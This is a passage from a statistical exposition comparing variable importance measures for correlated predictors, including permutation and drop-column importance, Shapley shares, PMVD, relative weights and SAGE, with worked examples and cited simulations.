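Bladen and Cutler (2024), in *Assessing agreement between permutation and dropout variable importance methods*, had already found the same pattern by simulation. They generated 12 predictors with variance 1. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.95 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent, with coefficients of 5, 5 and 2 for the first three and 0 for the rest.

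They fitted a linear regression to 1,000 observations and used another 1,000 to compute the errors. For permutation importance, they shuffled a column in the second set. For drop-column importance, they set a column to zero in the first set and refitted the model. They took the square roots of both scores and compared them across eight of the predictors: the four correlated ones and the four independent ones with coefficients 5, 5, 2 and 0.

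They ran the simulation with noise of standard deviation 1, where the model's R-squared was about 0.995, and again with a standard deviation of 10, where it was about 0.67. The table shows the correlations between the measures:

| Measures compared | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance and true coefficients | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Drop-column importance and t-statistics | 1.00 | 0.98 |
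| Drop-column importance and true coefficients | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Permutation importance and drop-column importance | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Noise made each of the two close matches slightly less close but did not make the two kinds of score agree. This is expected because the difference between them comes from the correlation between predictors and would remain with unlimited data.

Bladen and Cutler also tried shuffling a training column before the refit instead of setting it to zero. With low noise the two methods gave practically identical scores, and with high noise their scores had a correlation of 0.98. A shuffled column carries no information about the response, so its coefficient in the refitted model is near zero, much as if the column had been left out.

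The linear formula explains the figure of 0.70. Each predictor in the correlated group has a VIF of 15, so its unique part has a variance of 0.066. A correlated predictor with a coefficient of 5 has a drop-column importance of 25 × 0.066 = 1.7, while an independent predictor with a coefficient of 2 scores 4. Drop-column importance therefore ranks the weaker predictor higher. The square-root scores of all eight predictors, calculated this way, have a correlation of 0.70 with the true coefficients, the same as in the simulation.

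A different mix of predictors would have given a different correlation, because the two measures disagree only in comparisons between a correlated predictor and an independent one. Within each group of four, the square-root scores are proportional to the coefficients. In a simpler simulation with six independent predictors, every pair of measures had a correlation of nearly 1 when noise was low, and the average correlation was still 0.98 when noise cut R-squared to about 0.35.

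Bladen and Cutler conclude that analysts working with a machine learning model should use permutation importance on held-out data as a substitute for coefficients, and should drop the predictor and refit for a substitute for t-statistics. For linear regression, this advice follows from the formulas.

### Copies and groups

If two predictors are exact copies, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Parr and colleagues showed this with a random forest that predicted apartment rents with an R-squared of 0.85. Longitude had the highest drop-column importance. After they duplicated the longitude column and refitted the model, both copies scored zero, while permutation importance split the original score roughly equally between them.

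Near copies have a similar effect. Altmann simulated a response equal to the sum of four predictors plus a little noise, and raised the correlation between the first two from 0 to 0.99. The drop-column scores of those two fell in a linear regression and in two more flexible models, a random forest and a support vector machine. The linear formula gives each of them a score of 1 − c² for a correlation of c, which is 0.94 at a correlation of 0.25, 0.75 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.99. The 6% decrease at 0.25 is easily lost in sampling error, which explains why the correlated predictors did not clearly rank below the independent ones until the correlation reached about 0.5.

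Predictors in real data can overlap so much that none of them scores well. Parr and colleagues used 30 measurements to classify 569 breast tumours as malignant or benign. Their random forest was right about 95% of the time, yet no measurement had a notable drop-column importance. When they predicted each measurement from the other 29, the R-squared was above 0.9 for 12 of them and reached 0.995 for the mean radius of the cell nuclei. They could remove nine measurements together with little loss of accuracy.

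However, a list of low scores does not show which predictors can be dropped together, because each score is computed with every other predictor still in the model. If two predictors are copies of each other, either can be dropped, but dropping both may make the model much worse. An analyst who wants to discard several predictors needs to either recompute the scores after each removal, as with permutation importance, or test the whole set at once.

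Testing a group of predictors together means removing them all and refitting the model once. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) calls the rise in error leave-one-group-out importance. In a linear model, this equals the variance of the part of the group's combined contribution that the remaining predictors cannot predict. In the three-predictor example, removing x1 and x2 together raises the error by 4 units, because x3 cannot predict any of 2x1. The pair now ranks well above x3, whose importance is 1.

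The members' individual scores cannot replace this calculation. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) lists the problems with common shortcuts. Summing the scores favours large groups, averaging them hides a group in which only a few members matter, and taking the maximum treats the best member as if it represented the whole group. With redundant predictors, all three results are also far too low. For x1 and x2, the sum and the maximum are both 0.76 and the average is 0.38, but the group's true importance is 4.

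The gap can be even larger when both predictors in a pair matter. In one of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's designs, a pair of predictors affects the response only through its average. With a correlation of 0.9 and a linear effect of size 1, each predictor has a coefficient of 0.5 and a drop-column importance of 0.25 × 0.19 ≈ 0.05. Dropping both gives an importance of 0.95, ten times the sum of the individual scores.

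A group gets a single score, which doesn't show which member carries the information. For example, the null predictor x2 shares the score of 4 with x1. The analyst also has to choose the groups, and in the population a group's score can never fall when it gains a member, so a large group may rank first only because it is large. Testing every possible group is impractical with more than a few predictors, since 20 predictors form over a million groups.

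Verdinelli and Wasserman propose growing the group step by step instead of fixing it in advance. The analyst starts with one predictor, adds whichever remaining one is most correlated with the group, and recomputes the score, repeating until every predictor is in. A plot of the scores shows where predictors are redundant. For x1 the scores are 0.76, 4 and 5, and the jump at the second step shows that x2 had supplied much of the same information when only x1 was dropped. But the scores for x2 are 0, 4 and 5, an even bigger jump, although x2 has no effect of its own. The plot therefore shows that the two predictors matter jointly, but not which one is responsible.

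### When redundancy should count

Parr and colleagues call drop-column importance a "ground truth" and write that it would be the default for random forests if computing power were unlimited. They expect it to rank predictors in roughly the same order as permutation importance. The three-predictor example shows that the two orders can differ even with unlimited data and a correct model, so an importance measure can be a ground truth only for a particular question.

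This score helps an analyst decide which predictors to do without. If measuring x1 costs money, the analyst can weigh that cost against 0.76, the accuracy lost by no longer measuring it. The same number is the accuracy gained by someone who has x2 and x3 and starts measuring x1. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend the score for such decisions about collecting data. Neither of the other two scores would help, because marginal association does not account for the predictors already available and permutation importance does not account for refitting.

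If the operator knows in advance that the sensor for x1 will be switched off and refits the model without x1, the error rises by only 0.76, compared with 8 when the sensor breaks without warning.

Drop-column importance also avoids predicting for impossible combinations of values, because every prediction uses real observations. Verdinelli and Wasserman add that it has a clear meaning, as the increase in prediction error from omitting a predictor, but they recommend a modified version. This version divides the score by the variance of the predictor's unique part, which gives b_j² in a linear model.

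It is also good at separating predictors that belong in the equation from those merely correlated with them, since even a small score can be reliably different from zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested this with flexible models on data where they knew the equation. They took as many top-ranked predictors as the equation contained and counted how many were in it. When responses were linear or flat below a threshold, an average of 94% to 99% of the chosen predictors were in the equation, even though some designs had correlations of 0.9.

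The objection to the measure is that strong predictors look irrelevant when others can replace them. Altmann calls the low scores of correlated predictors errors because those predictors had the same coefficients as the independent ones, but the scores are errors only if they are supposed to recover coefficients.

A low score can therefore mean either that the predictor is useless or that it is strong but replaceable, and the score alone is not enough to determine which. Parr and colleagues suggest predicting each predictor from all the others, as they did with the tumour measurements. If that prediction is poor, a low score means the predictor adds little. If it is accurate, both explanations remain possible, and the predictor's marginal association or a group score can help to decide between them.

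The score also describes the fitting method more than any one model. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that when a method selects its own predictors, removing one can change which others it selects. The two models being compared may then have few predictors in common. The score is acceptable for deciding what to measure, but poor for auditing a model already in use, because the refitted models are not the one in use.

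Finally, the ranking depends on which other columns are in the dataset. Without x2, the drop-column importance of x1 is 4 and x1 ranks first. x2 has a coefficient of zero and doesn't improve predictions when x1 is present, but adding it lowers the score of x1 to 0.76 and puts x1 behind x3. Two studies of the same process can rank x1 and x3 in opposite orders only because one also recorded x2.

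## Dividing explained variance among correlated predictors

Users of importance scores often want percentages that add up to 100, but the scores covered so far cannot provide them when predictors are correlated. In the three-predictor example, the predictors together explain 5 units of variance, but the marginal associations add up to 8.24 and the drop-column scores to 1.76. Several other methods split the 5 units exactly, but the share they assign to the null predictor x2 ranges from zero to almost a third.

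### Why there is no unique split

Two predictors with coefficients b1 and b2 explain this much variance:

b1²·Var(x1) + b2²·Var(x2) + 2b1b2·Cov(x1, x2)

Each of the squared terms involves only one predictor. The last term involves both, so dividing it between them requires choosing a rule. It is zero when the predictors are uncorrelated, which is why the split is then unique. It is negative when the predictors offset each other, for example when they are positively correlated and their coefficients have opposite signs.

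An analyst could instead enter the predictors one at a time and credit each with its gain in explained variance. These gains always add up to the total, but they depend on the order of entry. Grömping illustrates this with data on fertility in 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. Five predictors together explained 50.2% of the variance in fertility. Two of them were the percentage of army draftees with the top mark in an exam and the percentage with more than the minimum schooling. When the exam was entered before schooling, it was credited with 72.5% of the explained variance and schooling with 12.4%. In the reverse order, the exam was credited with 2.6% and schooling with 73.8%.

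Even when the shared term is zero, the variance credited to each predictor can depend on the order of entry. In the three-predictor example, the shared term is zero because x2 has a coefficient of zero. If x1 enters first, it explains 4 units and leaves nothing for x2. If x2 enters first, it explains 3.24 and leaves 0.76 for x1. Methods that divide only the shared term therefore give x2 nothing, while methods that average over orders give it part of the 3.24.

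### The Hoffman–Pratt product

The simplest rule gives each predictor half of every shared term it is involved in. A predictor's share is then its coefficient times its covariance with the response:

Hoffman–Pratt share = b_j·Cov(y, x_j)

One way to define a predictor's share of the explained variance is its coefficient times its covariance with the response y. The shares add up to the covariance between y and the model's prediction, which for least squares equals the explained variance. Dividing a share by the variance of y gives the predictor's standardised coefficient times its correlation with y. Hoffman proposed this product in 1960, and Pratt defended it in 1987 with a set of axioms that only this measure satisfies.

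In the three-predictor example, the shares are 2 × 2 = 4 for x1, 0 × 1.8 = 0 for x2, and 1 × 1 = 1 for x3.

A share can be negative, however. Suppose the coefficient of x2 is −0.5 instead of 0. The covariance of x2 with y is then −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, so its share is −0.5 × 1.3 = −0.65. The share of x1 is 2 × 1.55 = 3.10. Removing x2 would still raise the error by 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.05, so its negative share does not mean that it makes the predictions worse.

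A predictor can also have a share of zero and still improve prediction. If the coefficient of x2 is −1.8, its covariance with y is zero, and so is its share, but removing it would raise the error by 3.24 × 0.19 = 0.62. Here x2 is a suppressor variable, a predictor that is uncorrelated with the response but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another predictor.

Grömping rejects the product because it can produce negative shares. She writes that its current advocates treat a negative share as a sign of something abnormal and draw no conclusions about importance until they have found the cause.

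### The Shapley share

The Shapley share is a predictor's gain in explained variance, averaged over all possible orders of entry. It cannot be negative, because adding a predictor never lowers the explained variance in the population.

For two predictors with variance 1 and correlation c, there are only two orders. If x1 enters first, it explains its squared covariance with y:

(b1 + b2c)² = b1² + 2b1b2c + b2²c²

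If it enters last, it explains only what its unique part contributes, which is b1²(1 − c²). The average of the two is:

Shapley share of x1 = b1² + b1b2c + ½c²(b2² − b1²)

The first two terms are the Hoffman–Pratt product. The last term moves credit from the predictor with the larger squared coefficient to the other one, and moves more credit as the correlation grows. At a correlation of 1, the two shares are equal.

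In the three-predictor example, x3 always adds 1 unit, whatever the order. The other two shares are:

- x1: (4 + 0.76) / 2 = 2.38
- x2: (0 + 3.24) / 2 = 1.62

The null predictor x2 therefore ranks above x3, as it does whenever its correlation c with x1 exceeds 0.71, because its share is 2c². Giving x2 a real effect can lower its share. With a coefficient of −0.5, x2 offsets part of the effect of x1, so its share falls to 0.87 and it ranks below x3.

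The p predictors can enter a model in p! orders, but a predictor's gain depends only on which predictors came before it, so a program needs to fit only one model for each subset of predictors. Shabuz and Garthwaite (2019), in *Contribution of individual variables to the regression sum of squares*, report that existing software handled 12 predictors in 0.28 seconds but could not handle 20. In their simulations, 500 random orders gave a good approximation.

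The name LMG comes from Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed the share in 1980. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) lists several later reinventions. One, hierarchical partitioning, applies the same average to other measures of fit, including those for yes-or-no responses.

The name Shapley comes from game theory, where the same average divides a payoff among cooperating players. In regression, the players are the predictors, and the payoff of a group is the variance it explains. Shapley proved in 1953 that only this average satisfies four axioms:

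- The shares add up to the total.
- Players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If two games are added together, so are the shares.

The axiom about players who add nothing does not apply to x2, because x2 adds 3.24 when x1 is absent, even though it adds nothing when x1 is present.

Critics question whether models without x1 should count. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that most subsets of predictors make poor models, and Shabuz and Garthwaite note that one could judge a predictor's importance in a model from that model alone. In the example, all of x2's share comes from models without x1, which nobody who had measured x1 would choose.

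### Dominance analysis

Dominance analysis, which Budescu introduced in 1993, also computes the Shapley share, under the name of general dominance. It then compares the predictors pair by pair. One predictor completely dominates another if it adds more to every model that contains neither of them.

In the three-predictor example, x1 completely dominates x2, because x1 adds 4 and x2 adds 3.24, whether or not x3 is present. But x1 does not completely dominate x3. It adds more than x3 to an empty model (4 against 1) but less to a model that already contains x2 (0.76 against 1). x2 does not completely dominate x3 either, because it adds nothing once x1 is present. The ranking by Shapley shares therefore depends on which models are averaged, and this can't be seen from the shares alone.

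Dominance analysis also gives a joint contribution, which is the variance a predictor explains by itself minus its Shapley share. It is 1.62 for both x1 and x2 and zero for x3. Grömping recommends reporting joint contributions next to the shares. She is wary of the full set of pairwise comparisons, which soon becomes confusing, and suggests putting the effort into improving the model instead.

### PMVD

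Feldman designed the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) so that a predictor with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero. Like the Shapley share, it averages the gains over all orders, but with unequal weights that depend on the data.

To calculate an order's weight, the analyst enters the predictors one at a time in that order. After each step except the last, the analyst records how much explained variance the remaining predictors would add. The weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of these amounts, so orders that explain most of the variance early get large weights.

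In the three-predictor example, nothing remains to be explained once x1 and x3 are both in the model. For the two orders that put x2 last, the product is therefore zero and the weight infinite, so these orders receive all the weight. In both, x1 adds 4, x3 adds 1 and x2 adds nothing.

With two predictors of variance 1, PMVD simply divides the explained variance in proportion to the squared coefficients:

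PMVD share of x1 = b1² / (b1² + b2²) × explained variance

With more predictors there is no such simple formula. Grömping tabulates the weights for three predictors, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring ones. When the coefficients are 4, 1 and 0.3, the order from largest to smallest coefficient gets 83% of the weight. When all the coefficients are 1, no order gets more than 21%.

PMVD takes more computation than the Shapley share. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) describes a recursion that needs only one R-squared per subset instead of a calculation for every order of the predictors. The recursion has to start from the loss in R-squared when a subset is removed, but Coleman's formula uses the R-squared of the subset on its own. For x1 and x2, this would give shares of 2.21 and 1.79 instead of 4 and 0.

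*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) extends the same idea beyond linear models. It introduces proportional marginal effects because Shapley shares assign variance to inputs that do not appear in a model's equations.

### Johnson's relative weights

Johnson's relative weights, published in 2000, avoid fitting a model for every subset. They use a set of uncorrelated stand-ins for the predictors. The calculation has three steps, shown here for x1 and x2:

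1. Construct uncorrelated variables z1 and z2 that are as close as possible to x1 and x2. Each predictor has a correlation of 0.85 with its own stand-in and 0.53 with the other one.
2. Regress y on the stand-ins. Because they are uncorrelated, each explains a definite amount of variance: 2.87 for z1 and 1.13 for z2.
3. Divide each stand-in's amount among the original predictors in proportion to their squared correlations with it, which are 0.72 and 0.28.

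The result for x1 is 0.72 × 2.87 + 0.28 × 1.13 = 2.38, and for x2 it is 0.28 × 2.87 + 0.72 × 1.13 = 1.62. These equal the Shapley shares exactly. The two methods always agree for two predictors, and they still agree here because x3 is independent of x1 and x2.

An older method stops after step 2 and assigns all 2.87 to x1. Johnson objected that a stand-in can represent its predictor poorly when correlations are strong.

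With three or more correlated predictors, relative weights only approximate the Shapley shares. According to *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (2025), Johnson's weights were closer to the Shapley shares than those of an earlier method in 28 of the 31 real and simulated datasets he compared them on. Grömping recommends relative weights when there are too many predictors to compute the Shapley shares, but she reports that other statisticians consider the weights theoretically flawed and want analysts to stop using them.

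### The splits compared

The table shows the shares in the three-predictor example and in the version where x2 has a coefficient of −0.5:

| Population value | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient of x2 is 0** | | | |
| Shapley share (LMG) | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Relative weights | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1 |
| PMVD | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hoffman–Pratt product | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Coefficient of x2 is −0.5** | | | |
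| Shapley share (LMG) | 1.58 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Relative weights | 1.58 | 0.87 | 1 |
| PMVD | 2.31 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Hoffman–Pratt product | 3.10 | −0.65 | 1 |

Every method assigns 1 unit to x3 and the rest to x1 and x2 together. The methods differ only in how they divide credit within a correlated group. The shares also don't measure how much the error would rise if a predictor were removed. In the original example, removing x1 raises the error by 0.76, while its share is 2.38 or 4.

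In the Swiss data all the predictors are correlated to some degree. The table shows Grömping's results, with each row scaled to add up to 100%:

| Measure | Farm jobs | Exam | Schooling | Catholic | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal association | 5.8 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 10.2 | 0.3 |
| Shapley share | 6.1 | 38.7 | 45.9 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Relative weights | 6.5 | 36.1 | 47.7 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
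| Hoffman–Pratt product | 6.9 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| PMVD | 4.8 | 23.5 | 64.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Drop-column importance | 16.2 | 9.6 | 61.9 | 9.8 | 2.5 |

Schooling ranks first in every row, but the exam's share varies from 9.6% to 41.4%. The Shapley share and relative weights are closer to marginal association, while PMVD and the Hoffman–Pratt product give schooling about as much as drop-column importance does. All four splits rank the exam second, but drop-column importance ranks it fourth.

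### Criteria for a good split

Grömping collects four criteria from the literature. The shares should add up to the explained variance, and none should be negative. A predictor with a coefficient of zero should get a share of zero, which she calls exclusion, and any other predictor should get a nonzero share, which she calls inclusion.

| Criterion | Shapley share | Relative weights | PMVD | Hoffman–Pratt |
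|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares add up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No negative shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exclusion | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only PMVD meets all four criteria, and Feldman considered the Shapley share inadmissible because it fails exclusion. Grömping agrees that shares must add up and must not be negative, but she disputes that exclusion is always desirable. The choice between PMVD and the Shapley share depends mostly on this disagreement.

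### When a zero coefficient deserves credit

Grömping accepts exclusion for pure prediction but objects to it when users want to know what influences the response. She draws two causal diagrams that lead to the same regression equation.

In one diagram, predictor A influences predictors B and C, and all three can directly influence the response. If A has no direct influence, its coefficient is zero, but changing A still changes the response through B and C, so a share of zero for A is not reasonable. In the other diagram, B influences A and C. If A again has no direct influence, its coefficient is zero and changing A does not change the response, so a share of zero is reasonable. The analyst cannot tell from the regression which diagram is correct.

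The three-predictor example has the same ambiguity, because its correlations and coefficients are compatible with either causal direction between x1 and x2. If x2 influences x1, raising x2 by one unit raises x1 by 0.9 and y by 1.8. If x1 influences x2 instead, raising x2 has no effect on y.

If x2 comes before x1 causally, it is natural to enter x2 first, which gives 3.24 to x2 and 0.76 to x1. If x1 comes first, the natural split is 4 for x1 and 0 for x2. Each predictor's Shapley share is the average of its shares in these two splits. Grömping defends this averaging as a precaution against uncertainty about the causal structure.

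This defence is reasonable only if the analyst doesn't know which predictor comes first. The share of x2 is not 1.62 under either causal order, and x2 has no effect at all if an unmeasured variable instead drives both x1 and x2. An analyst who knows the causal order, for instance because one predictor was fixed years before the other, can use that order and has no reason to average.

Coleman also recommends the Shapley share for explanation and PMVD for prediction. Grömping warns about using either measure causally. An intervention may change the correlations between predictors as well as the predictor it targets, so the shares may not predict its effect on the variance of the response. She would prefer a model based on causal theory. Without one, she regards predictors with large shares as natural candidates for intervention.

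### How much the estimates vary

Grömping also compared how precisely the Shapley share and PMVD can be estimated. She simulated regressions with four predictors and repeated each setting 500 times. She varied:

- the correlations, from −0.9 to 0.9 in one design and from −0.3 to 0.9 in another
- the coefficients, using seven sets that ranged from all equal to very unequal, some with zeros
- the distribution of the predictors, either normal or skewed
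- the sample size, 100 or 1,000
- the true R-squared, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9

PMVD estimates varied clearly more than Shapley shares when the predictors were positively correlated, and sometimes when they had strong negative correlations. For moderate negative correlations, PMVD was usually slightly more stable. It was also very stable for predictors with a coefficient of zero. Grömping prefers the Shapley share for stability because PMVD's advantages were mostly small and its disadvantages larger.

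The formulas for two predictors show why. Suppose both have coefficients of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so either method should give each predictor half the explained variance. With 100 observations and noise of variance 1, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.23, and the two errors tend to have opposite signs, so estimates of 1.23 and 0.77 would not be unusual. With those estimates, PMVD divides the explained variance 72% to 28%, while the Shapley shares are 52% and 48%. PMVD depends directly on the coefficients, which the data determine poorly, while the Shapley shares depend mainly on how much each predictor explains by itself, which is easier to estimate.

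However, an estimate can be stable partly because the quantity it estimates is insensitive to the difference the user wants to detect. In the three-predictor example, as the correlation between x1 and x2 approaches 1, their Shapley shares both approach 2, even though their coefficients are still 2 and 0.

Estimates of the Shapley share can be less certain than software output implies. Grömping mentions simulations in which bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from resampling the data, missed the true value up to about twice as often as they should have.

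### Whether sharing credit cures correlation

Some researchers present Shapley shares as the solution to the problem of correlated predictors. Verdinelli and Wasserman test this claim with four limiting cases of a linear model that has d predictors, each with variance 1. The coefficient of x1 is β, and every other coefficient is γ. The predictors are either independent or exact copies of each other.

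| Case | Coefficients | Predictors | Drop-column importance of x1 | Shapley share of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only x1 has an effect | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | Only x1 has an effect | Copies | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | Only the others have an effect | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Only the others have an effect | Copies | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

With ten predictors and nonzero coefficients of 1, x1 has a Shapley share of 1 if it is the only predictor with an effect and is uncorrelated with the others. Its share falls to 0.1 if the other nine are copies of it. If the other nine have effects and x1 has none, its share is 0 when the predictors are uncorrelated and 8.1 when they are all copies of each other. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that correlation distorts the Shapley share in both directions.

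Their preprint gives γ²d² for case 4, but this cannot be right. With ten predictors and γ = 1, x1's share would be 100, although all the predictors together explain only 81. The copies are interchangeable, so each must get one tenth of 81, or 8.1, which matches the general formula earlier in the preprint. The correction does not affect their conclusion.

Exact copies make the test less decisive than it looks, because the data cannot then determine the coefficients. A response equal to x1 is also equal to the average of the nine copies. The first description fits case 2 and the second fits case 4, but the Shapley share of x1 is 0.1 under both, and no measure calculated from the data could distinguish them. This objection does not apply to nearly identical predictors. With a correlation of 0.99 in the three-predictor example, the coefficients are still well defined, and x2 gets 1.96 units while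 x1 gets 2.04.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also argues that Shapley values and drop-column importance "dramatically underestimate" the importance of predictors that depend on others.

### SAGE and its two versions

Shapley additive global importance (SAGE) extends the Shapley share to any predictive model and error measure. It scores a group of predictors by how much using that group reduces error compared with always predicting the mean. A predictor's SAGE value is the further reduction in error from adding it, averaged over all orders of adding the predictors. For a linear model with squared error, the population SAGE value is therefore the Shapley share.

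Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested SAGE on two predictors with a correlation of 0.6, only one of which appeared in the equation for the response. They fitted gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, to 10,000 observations and repeated this 100 times. SAGE gave the irrelevant predictor a clearly positive importance. Under the two-predictor formula, that predictor's population share is half the squared correlation, or 18% of the explained variance, so more data would not remove it.

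Computing SAGE requires predictions from incomplete sets of predictors. An analyst can average the full model's predictions over plausible values of the missing predictors instead of refitting the model. In conditional SAGE, these values depend on the predictors that are present. Marginal SAGE ignores this dependence, which reduces computation but changes what the score measures.

For a correct linear model with squared error, marginal SAGE equals the Hoffman–Pratt product. With two predictors of variance 1 and correlation c, using x1 first lowers the error by b1² + 2b1b2c, and using it last lowers the error by b1². The average is b1² + b1b2c. A predictor with a coefficient of zero therefore gets a share of zero, but other predictors can get negative shares. Reyero Lobo and colleagues state that marginal SAGE is zero only for predictors that add nothing once the others are known. The suppressor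 variable with a coefficient of −1.8 is a counterexample, because its share is zero even though it improves the model's predictions.

### The case for sharing credit

Defenders of the Shapley share reply that its purpose is to divide credit among correlated predictors. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, apply it to computer simulations with dependent inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote them as saying that it allocates a group's mutual contribution to the individual inputs. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes the result for two correlated inputs as an "equitable distribution" of what they explain jointly. Verdinelli and Wasserman also quote another defence, that the Shapley share gives two duplicate predictors equal positive scores instead of zero.

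Percentages are also easy to communicate. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes the shares as convenient because they are positive and add up to one, but also notes limitations that led researchers to develop new indices.

The reply works for a user who wants to divide a fixed total and has no reason to prefer one correlated predictor to another, but not for a user who wants to find predictors that can be ignored. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) reports that researchers use the name "Shapley's joke" for giving credit to an input that is not in the model, and warns that this can be counterproductive when deciding which inputs to hold constant. Verdinelli and Wasserman add that a share of 7.2, unlike a drop-column score, has no direct meaning.

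Treating columns equally can also inflate the share of a duplicated predictor. Adding an exact copy of x2 to the three-predictor example lowers the share of x1 from 2.38 to 1.84. Each copy of x2 gets 1.08, so both still rank above x3. Together they get 2.16, up from 1.62 for x2 alone, although the copy adds no information. An analyst can prevent this by treating correlated predictors as a single player, an option that Coleman describes for both the Shapley share and PMVD. The group of x1, x2 and any number of copies then gets 4, and x3 gets 1.

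## Nonlinear responses and interactions

The formulas for linear regression still hold when the true relationship is curved, but they describe the best straight-line approximation to it. This approximation depends on where the data lie, and it can give a score of zero to the only predictor that matters. Flexible models avoid this problem, but different importance measures still give different scores. Correlation lowers the scores of straight-line effects, curved effects and interactions by different amounts, and the measures count interactions differently even when the predictors are independent.

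### The best straight line

Suppose y = x² exactly, where x has a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. The covariance of x with x² is 2m, so the least-squares slope is 2m and the permutation importance of x is 2 × (2m)² = 8m². The straight line explains 4m² of the variance of y, which is 4m² + 2.

| Mean of x | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the best straight line | 0 | 2 | 6 |
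| Permutation importance, linear model | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| Share of variance that the line explains | 0 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Permutation importance, model that fits the curve | 4 | 12 | 76 |

Every column uses the same equation. When x has a mean of 0, the falling left half of the parabola cancels the rising right half, so the linear model's slope for x is close to zero. When the mean is 3, nearly all the data lie on the right half, where the curve is close to straight.

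For normal predictors, each least-squares coefficient equals the average slope of the true function with respect to that predictor, a result known as Stein's lemma. For example, the slope of x² is 2x, so the coefficient of x is 2m when x has mean m. The result also holds for correlated predictors if they are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them has a normal distribution. A predictor that is absent from the true function then has a population coefficient of zero, however curved the other effects are.

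How well a straight line fits a nonlinear response depends as much on the shape of the predictor's distribution as on its centre. Reyero Lobo and colleagues test two versions of y = x1² + noise. In one, x1 is normal with mean 0, so a straight line explains none of the variance of x1². In the other, x1 follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is skewed and takes only positive values. The moments of that distribution imply that a straight line explains 83% of the variance of x1².

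A benchmark based on average slopes can miss the same nonlinear effects and interactions that a linear model misses. In the master's thesis *Variable importance measures for random forests*, Boon tested importance scores on five nonlinear equations, using average slopes as the true importances. One equation was y = x1·exp(x2)/(1 + x3²) + noise. With independent predictors centred on zero, the average slopes are 1.1, 0 and 0, so Boon counted the lasso as correct when it gave x2 and x3 scores of zero. But raising x2 from 0 to 1 multiplies the noise-free response by 2.7. This raises y when x1 is positive and lowers it when x1 is negative, so the average slope for x2 is zero. When Boon moved the means to 1, 2 and 2, and also changed the variances and correlations, the slopes became 4.5, 0.9 and −0.9. The forests then detected all three predictors, while the lasso detected only x1.

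### A stand-in for a curved effect

A linear model can also give the credit for a curved effect to another predictor. Let x1 be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y = x1². A second predictor is a noisy measurement of the same curve:

x2 = x1² − 1 + noise of variance 2

The response y has variance 2, x2 has variance 4, and their covariance is 2. The coefficient of x2 is therefore 2/4 = 0.5, and x2 explains 0.5² × 4 = 1, half the variance of y. Although x1 alone determines y, its coefficient is zero because it is uncorrelated with both y and x2.

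| Population value | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear model** | | |
| Variance explained alone | 0 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 0 | 2 |
| Drop-column importance | 0 | 1 |
| **Flexible model** | | |
| Variance explained alone | 2 | at least 1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 0 |
| Drop-column importance | at most 1 | 0 |

The bounds come from the straight line in x2, which already explains 1 unit. A curve in x2 can only do better.

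Every linear score ranks x2 first, and both predictors have a VIF of 1, so neither the scores nor the usual collinearity check reveals the problem. Agreement between several scores from the same linear model is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right. More data would make the wrong ranking look more convincing, because the t-statistic of x2 is around 10 with 100 observations and grows with the sample size. A plot of the residuals against x1 would show the missed nonlinearity, because their average follows a parabola in x1.

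If the analyst adds x1² as a column, its coefficient is 1 and the coefficient of x2 falls to zero. The importance of x1 then comes from two columns, x1 and x1², so the analyst has to shuffle or drop them together.

By Stein's lemma, this example cannot occur with jointly normal predictors, because y does not depend on x2 once x1 is known and the average slope for x2 is therefore zero. It occurs here because x2 contains the square of x1, a dependence that a correlation coefficient does not measure.

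### Scores in additive models

In an additive model, each predictor has its own curve and the response is the sum of these curves plus noise:

y = f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + … + noise

Suppose a flexible model has learned the curves correctly. Shuffling x_j then changes the prediction only by replacing f_j(x_j) with the value of the same curve at an independent draw. The noise has no relation to this change, so the rise in error is the average squared difference between the two values of the curve, which is twice the curve's variance:

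permutation importance = 2·Var(f_j(x_j))

Gregorutti and colleagues prove this formula for predictors with any correlations. The linear formula is the special case f_j(x_j) = b_j·x_j. They note that the general formula depends strongly on additivity and that an equally simple one seems hard to find for non-additive models.

Drop-column importance has a more general formula. *Disentangled Feature Importance* gives its population value under squared error as the variance that the best prediction still has when all the other predictors are held fixed, averaged over their values. In an additive model, the other curves are then constant, which leaves:

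drop-column importance = average of Var(f_j(x_j) given the other predictors)

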